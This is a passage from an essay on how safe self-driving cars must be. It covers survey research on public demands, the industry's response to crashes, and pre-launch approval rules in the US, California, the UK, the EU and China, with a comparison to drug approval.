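The harm a crash does to everyone else depends partly on how the public reacts. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies of what Americans demand from driverless cars, with 4,566 participants in total.

In the first, a nationally representative survey of 1,745 people, half the participants said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would take a ride-sharing trip in it. The other half answered the same question about a human driver. Only 11 percent said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. A 10 percent margin is the smallest in RAND's model. Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent.

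In a second survey, of 896 people, the median participant claimed to drive more safely than 76 percent of Americans. In both surveys, people who rated their own driving highly wanted self-driving cars to be safer. Most also demanded more safety from a computer than from a human driver, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

The third study, an online experiment with 1,925 people two months after Herzberg's death, tested whether people would accept a less safe car if they rated their own driving lower. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their average ranking of themselves from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and accepted less safe human drivers, but they didn't significantly lower their demands on self-driving cars. So overconfidence may not be why people demand so much of these cars, even though the two are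 correlated.

Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers in a survey could differ a great deal from what they do when they need a ride and a robotaxi is nearby. Waymo's popularity doesn't refute the survey findings, though, because its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and people might respond differently to cars with only 10 percent fewer.

Shariff and colleagues also warn companies against promising safety. In earlier research they cite, people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator, because the alarm was supposed to protect against fire. A startup that advertises its cars as lifesavers could face similar anger after a crash.

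Fear of self-driving cars rose after the Uber crash. In surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of people too afraid to ride in one went from 63 percent in October 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. By 2025 there had been another notorious crash, but the share had fallen to about six in ten, and 13 percent of drivers said they would trust such a car.

### Whether one crash sets back the whole industry

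Others shared Kalra's worry about a public backlash after a crash. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) lists overreaction to accidents as one of three psychological barriers to adoption. The crashes of 2018 and 2023 were a rough test of these fears.

Other companies kept getting permission to operate. Two and a half years after Herzberg's death, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix, the metropolitan area where she died. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco the following year. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 but left Waymo's in place.

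The crashes don't explain the collapse in funding, because the timing doesn't fit. In 2020, two years after the Uber crash, Volkswagen completed a deal to invest $1 billion in cash in Argo, and Embark was valued at $5 billion a year later. The slump came in 2022, when Aurora's shares fell about 80 percent and Argo closed. Embark's layoffs followed in early 2023, months before the Cruise crash. Investors had lost confidence that self-driving cars would make money soon, and technology stocks in general were falling. Waymo has since raised $16 billion.

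Waymo's share of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending rose from about 1 percent to over 14 percent, mostly in the 15 months after the Cruise crash there. The crash may have helped Waymo, because it led to Cruise's suspension, which removed Waymo's main driverless competitor.

Neither crash came close to shutting down the industry, and regulators and customers mostly distinguished between companies, though nobody can know how fast the industry would have grown without the crashes. A startup therefore has less reason to delay its launch for the industry's sake but more reason to delay for its own, because if it has a crash, its rivals may carry on and take its customers.

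Two crashes are a small sample, and each involved one victim and a large company that could pay the settlement. If a startup's car injured several children and the company went bankrupt without compensating them, politicians would have a much stronger reason to restrict other self-driving companies.

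## Who decides, and what proof the law asks for before launch

In parts of the United States, a startup can launch a driverless car without showing any official how well it drives. Under federal law, the company certifies its own vehicles and is responsible for any defects found later. California, however, requires permits, which it grants in stages. In the United Kingdom, the European Union and other countries that apply the United Nations vehicle rules, an authority must approve the automated system before launch.

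| | Evidence required before launch | Who checks it | Miles or crash rate named |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The company's certificate that the vehicle meets equipment and crash-protection standards | Nobody, unless the company needs an exemption | None |
| California | Road tests, crash and failure records, and a description of the safety case | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without |
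| United Kingdom | Evidence that the car can drive itself safely and legally | The transport department and its agencies | None |
| European Union | Safety documents, an audit and tests | A national approval authority | One death per 10 million hours, as an example |
| UN rules for automated lane keeping | Safety documents, an audit and tests | A national approval authority | None |

None of them sets a level of statistical confidence that the company must reach.

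### The company's own certificate

Under federal law, as summarized in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*, nobody may sell a vehicle for use on public roads unless its manufacturer certifies that it meets the federal safety standards or has an exemption. The standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. None of them tests how an automated system drives, so a startup that adds sensors and software to an ordinary car needs no federal permission to send it out with nobody inside.

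Zoox's vehicle, which has no manual controls, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). A company that keeps the steering wheel therefore faces less federal scrutiny before launch, even though the wheel doesn't protect pedestrians when no one is there to use it.

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, plans to start testing how the cars drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and write tests for them, so that a manufacturer knows for certain whether its car passes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency is further along with removing old requirements. In June 2026, it proposed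 to stop requiring brake pedals in cars that no human will ever drive, which would help Tesla launch its Cybercab.

The new tests may well be late. Congress ordered NHTSA to write 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had finished six, all after their deadlines. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026).

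The federal standards don't require a safety case either. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would require companies to have one. For now, the decision is mostly up to the states, and many require little proof. Texas, where Tesla began its service, started requiring a state authorization in 2026 but relies mainly on each company's own written statements.

### What federal crash reports can't show

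If nobody checks a car before launch, regulators have to notice quickly if it is dangerous. NHTSA can investigate a defect and force a recall. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and those reports are the only national record of them. The president of IIHS, the insurers' research institute, warned that the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

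Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, so the agency can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. It designed the reporting system to find defects and enforce recalls, and a single well-described crash can reveal a flaw. The reports are much less useful for showing that a fleet has twice the crash rate of human drivers when each crash looks ordinary.

The data on human drivers has gaps too. People report only about half of their crashes, whereas until 2025 a driverless car scraping its underside on a parking-lot ramp counted as a crash. NHTSA has since brought the damage thresholds closer together. Requiring companies to report their driverless miles by city and month would fix the largest gap and cost them almost nothing, because their cars already record the distance.

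### Comma.ai's two-week deadline

NHTSA can also ask questions before a product goes on sale. In 2016, Comma.ai, a startup run by the programmer George Hotz, was about to sell the Comma One, a $999 device that would have let certain Hondas and Acuras steer, accelerate and brake on the highway while the driver watched the road. Although the device only assisted drivers, the company faced a question similar to the one driverless-car companies face about what it had to show before selling.

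On October 27, NHTSA wrote to Hotz that it was concerned about the safety of his customers and other people on the road, and urged him to delay sales until he could ensure that the device was safe. It also ordered him to explain by November 10 how the device worked, where drivers could use it and how he had tested it. If he didn't answer, he faced fines of up to $21,000 a day. Hotz canceled the product on October 28, writing on Twitter that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

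On one reading, the request worked as it should. NHTSA asked what the company knew, without banning the device or requiring it to meet a particular crash rate. A company about to sell a device that steers other people's cars should have had most of the answers on file. Hotz canceled within a day, which suggests that he had little evidence to show or didn't think presenting it was worth the trouble.

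The other reading is that Hotz cancelled a useful product because he was threatened with daily fines. A large carmaker has lawyers to answer the regulator's letters, while a small startup may have to take engineers off their work. Hotz may also have expected each answer to lead to more questions. Tesla was already selling Autopilot, so stopping Comma.ai didn't keep this kind of technology off the road.

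Later events give some support to the second reading. Comma.ai released its software free of charge a month later, and afterward sold hardware on which drivers could install it themselves. In 2020, *Consumer Reports* rated the resulting system above the driver-assistance systems from Tesla and General Motors. But that system had four more years of work behind it, so the rating doesn't show that the Comma One was ready in 2016. The free release also made it less clear who was responsible for the software in a particular car, which NHTSA almost certainly didn't want.

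I think the request itself was reasonable, and the two-week deadline much less so.

 Asking a company to describe its own testing is a light burden if it has done the testing.

### California's permits

Under rules California adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. Previously, a company could apply for a deployment permit without having held a testing permit, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each testing stage as 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

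These distances are far too short to measure safety. A hundred cars driving 150 miles a day each would finish the 50,000-mile stage in less than four days. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, average human drivers would cover that distance without an injury crash 83 percent of the time. A car with five times that crash rate would do so 39 percent of the time. The DMV can use the requirement to catch a very dangerous car, but can learn almost nothing from it about a car that is only somewhat worse than human drivers.

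The public is already exposed to cars without a safety driver during the second 50,000 miles, although the state calls that stage "testing."

Besides the mileage, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the application to include records of crashes, certain braking events and cars that got stuck in traffic, along with a description of the safety case. The company certifies that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the cars are safe. The DMV then has to be satisfied that they pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The previous rule required cars to be "safe to operate on public roads." Neither version sets a crash rate or a human benchmark, so officials have to judge what risk is unreasonable.

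It is less clear how closely regulators examine the safety case. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department will check whether the safety case is complete when a company applies, and refer to it when investigating incidents. A complete safety case can still be wrong. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence can be highly technical and very long. The department can consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

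A company with a permit must complete at least 25,000 more test miles for a car and apply again before making any of seven kinds of change. These include new areas, new types of road, different hours and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, objected that changing a truck's hours or adding a few local roads could require 250,000 miles. That seems like a lot for a few local roads, though driving at night can be a real change in conditions.

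A company can replace most of its driving software, or expand from 100 cars to 5,000 on the same roads, without amending its permit, though both changes matter more than those on the list.

California's rules are stronger on what happens after launch. Companies must now report their mileage to the state, which fills the main gap in the federal data, though only for California. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, location, speed or hours without suspending the whole permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard," meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. In November 2026, it used this reasoning to bar Waymo from freeways without waiting for an injury (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

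A new state law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### Approval first

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles compare the car with a careful and competent driver. An authorized company takes legal responsibility for how the car drives. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

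A permit scheme for passenger services, run by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, opened on May 15, 2026. It allows trials with or without a safety driver. Uber and Wayve used an older route when they launched in London on September 3. Transport for London licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver has to sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible. Their trial covers up to 15 cars for one year, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that no operator had finished even the first stage of the new permit process in London by the time of the launch.

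The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer submits its safety analysis, and a national authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. As first adopted, the rules covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. The rules give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk, but manufacturers may justify another measure.

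At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show, from driving alone, that it meets this rate with 95 percent confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 34 years. The authority therefore has to accept an estimate based on analysis, simulation and much less driving, as regulators elsewhere do.

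The UN rules let participating countries recognize one another's approvals, but the United States doesn't take part. Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. In some scenarios, its benchmark is a model of a skilled driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. This is a clear standard for responding to a car that cuts in ahead, but most of a city robotaxi's driving is harder to define with a formula.

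China mostly uses local pilot permits. Cities such as Wuhan and Beijing let companies move in steps from cars with a safety driver to cars without one, within set areas. National ministries have also run a separate pilot program for approving vehicles since 2023. National trial rules from 2021 require at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers (about 620 miles) of testing in the area, with no crash that was the test car's fault, before a company carries passengers in a demonstration. A careless human driver could easily cover that distance without a crash.

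### The comparison with new medicines

People who want approval before launch often point to medicines. Since 1962, American companies have had to show the government that a new drug is both safe and effective before they can sell it. The reasons for this rule apply quite well to self-driving cars. Patients can't judge a drug by looking at it, the seller profits if it is approved, and withdrawing it can't undo a death. Pedestrians have an even stronger claim to protection than patients, because patients choose to take the drug.

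Regulators approve a drug before trials can rule out rare harms, then watch for those harms once many more people are taking it. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the zero-failure formula rules out only a risk above about one in 1,000. An equivalent rule for cars would require good evidence about common crashes and a reporting system that could detect rare ones later, but not 275 million miles without a death before launch.

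An authority can refuse a driverless car that fails a test without treating a pass as proof of safety, so testing can be useful even though there is no accepted test. The Michigan examiners needed only a simulator to find that Autoware crashed about every 330 miles. The California DMV acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists, and a driving system may change every month, while the pill in a drug trial stays the same. The risk is that companies will advertise approval as proof of safety, and passengers will believe them.

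Another reply is that approval favors rich companies, which is a bigger concern for trucks than for cars. California's application fee is $3,275, and ten cars could drive 50,000 miles in about a month, so its rules for cars shouldn't stop a serious startup. But heavy trucks need a million test miles in total, including 200,000 in California, according to Inside Global Tech. Aurora, one of the best-funded companies in the field, had driven only 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026.

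Requiring statistical proof would cost far more. Suppose the law required 14 million supervised miles, the distance needed to rule out a serious-injury crash rate as high as that of human drivers. At 25 miles per hour and $40 an hour, the safety drivers' pay alone would come to about $22 million, more than Starsky Robotics ever raised. The result would still show only how safe the car was with a human ready to take over.

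Delay also does harm, though very little when the law holds back one startup. Making the whole industry wait for an agency as slow as NHTSA could lead to many deaths. This is a good reason to let regulators approve small pilots on limited evidence, but a weak reason to have no approval requirement.

The medical model fits best with a staged release. California has the steps but doesn't tie the last permit to the number of cars.

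### What a startup owes when the law lets it launch

In a state without a serious permit process, nobody in government has weighed the evidence about a particular startup's car. Self-certification leaves that judgment to the company because it knows most about its product, so the company has to actually weigh the evidence itself. It still has this duty when the launch is legal, though a startup might argue that it owes the public nothing more because legislators have weighed the risks, and that a company that holds back will only lose to one that doesn't.

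Under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting federal standards doesn't exempt a company from liability under common law. A startup can satisfy every federal standard, launch legally, and still have to pay damages to an injured pedestrian because it failed to take reasonable care.

The startup should also be honest with people about what it doesn't know. At a minimum, it should publish its driverless miles and every crash, even where nobody requires it, so that outsiders can calculate its crash rate. This can hurt a careful company, because one injury crash in its first 100,000 miles would put its rate at nearly three times the human benchmark, even though average human drivers would have about a 31 percent chance of at least one such crash over that distance. The company can publish that calculation alongside its crash data.

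The startup should be able to pay for the harm it might do. California requires proof that a company can cover $5 million in damages, but that amount would leave most of the victims' losses unpaid after a $60 million crash. If the startup can't find more insurance it can afford, that is a reason to start with fewer cars on slower streets.

Finally, a startup shouldn't choose a state because officials there ask fewer questions. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where it needed no such permit. Wide roads and dry weather are safety reasons to go to Arizona, but a startup that is going because its evidence wouldn't satisfy California should gather better evidence first.
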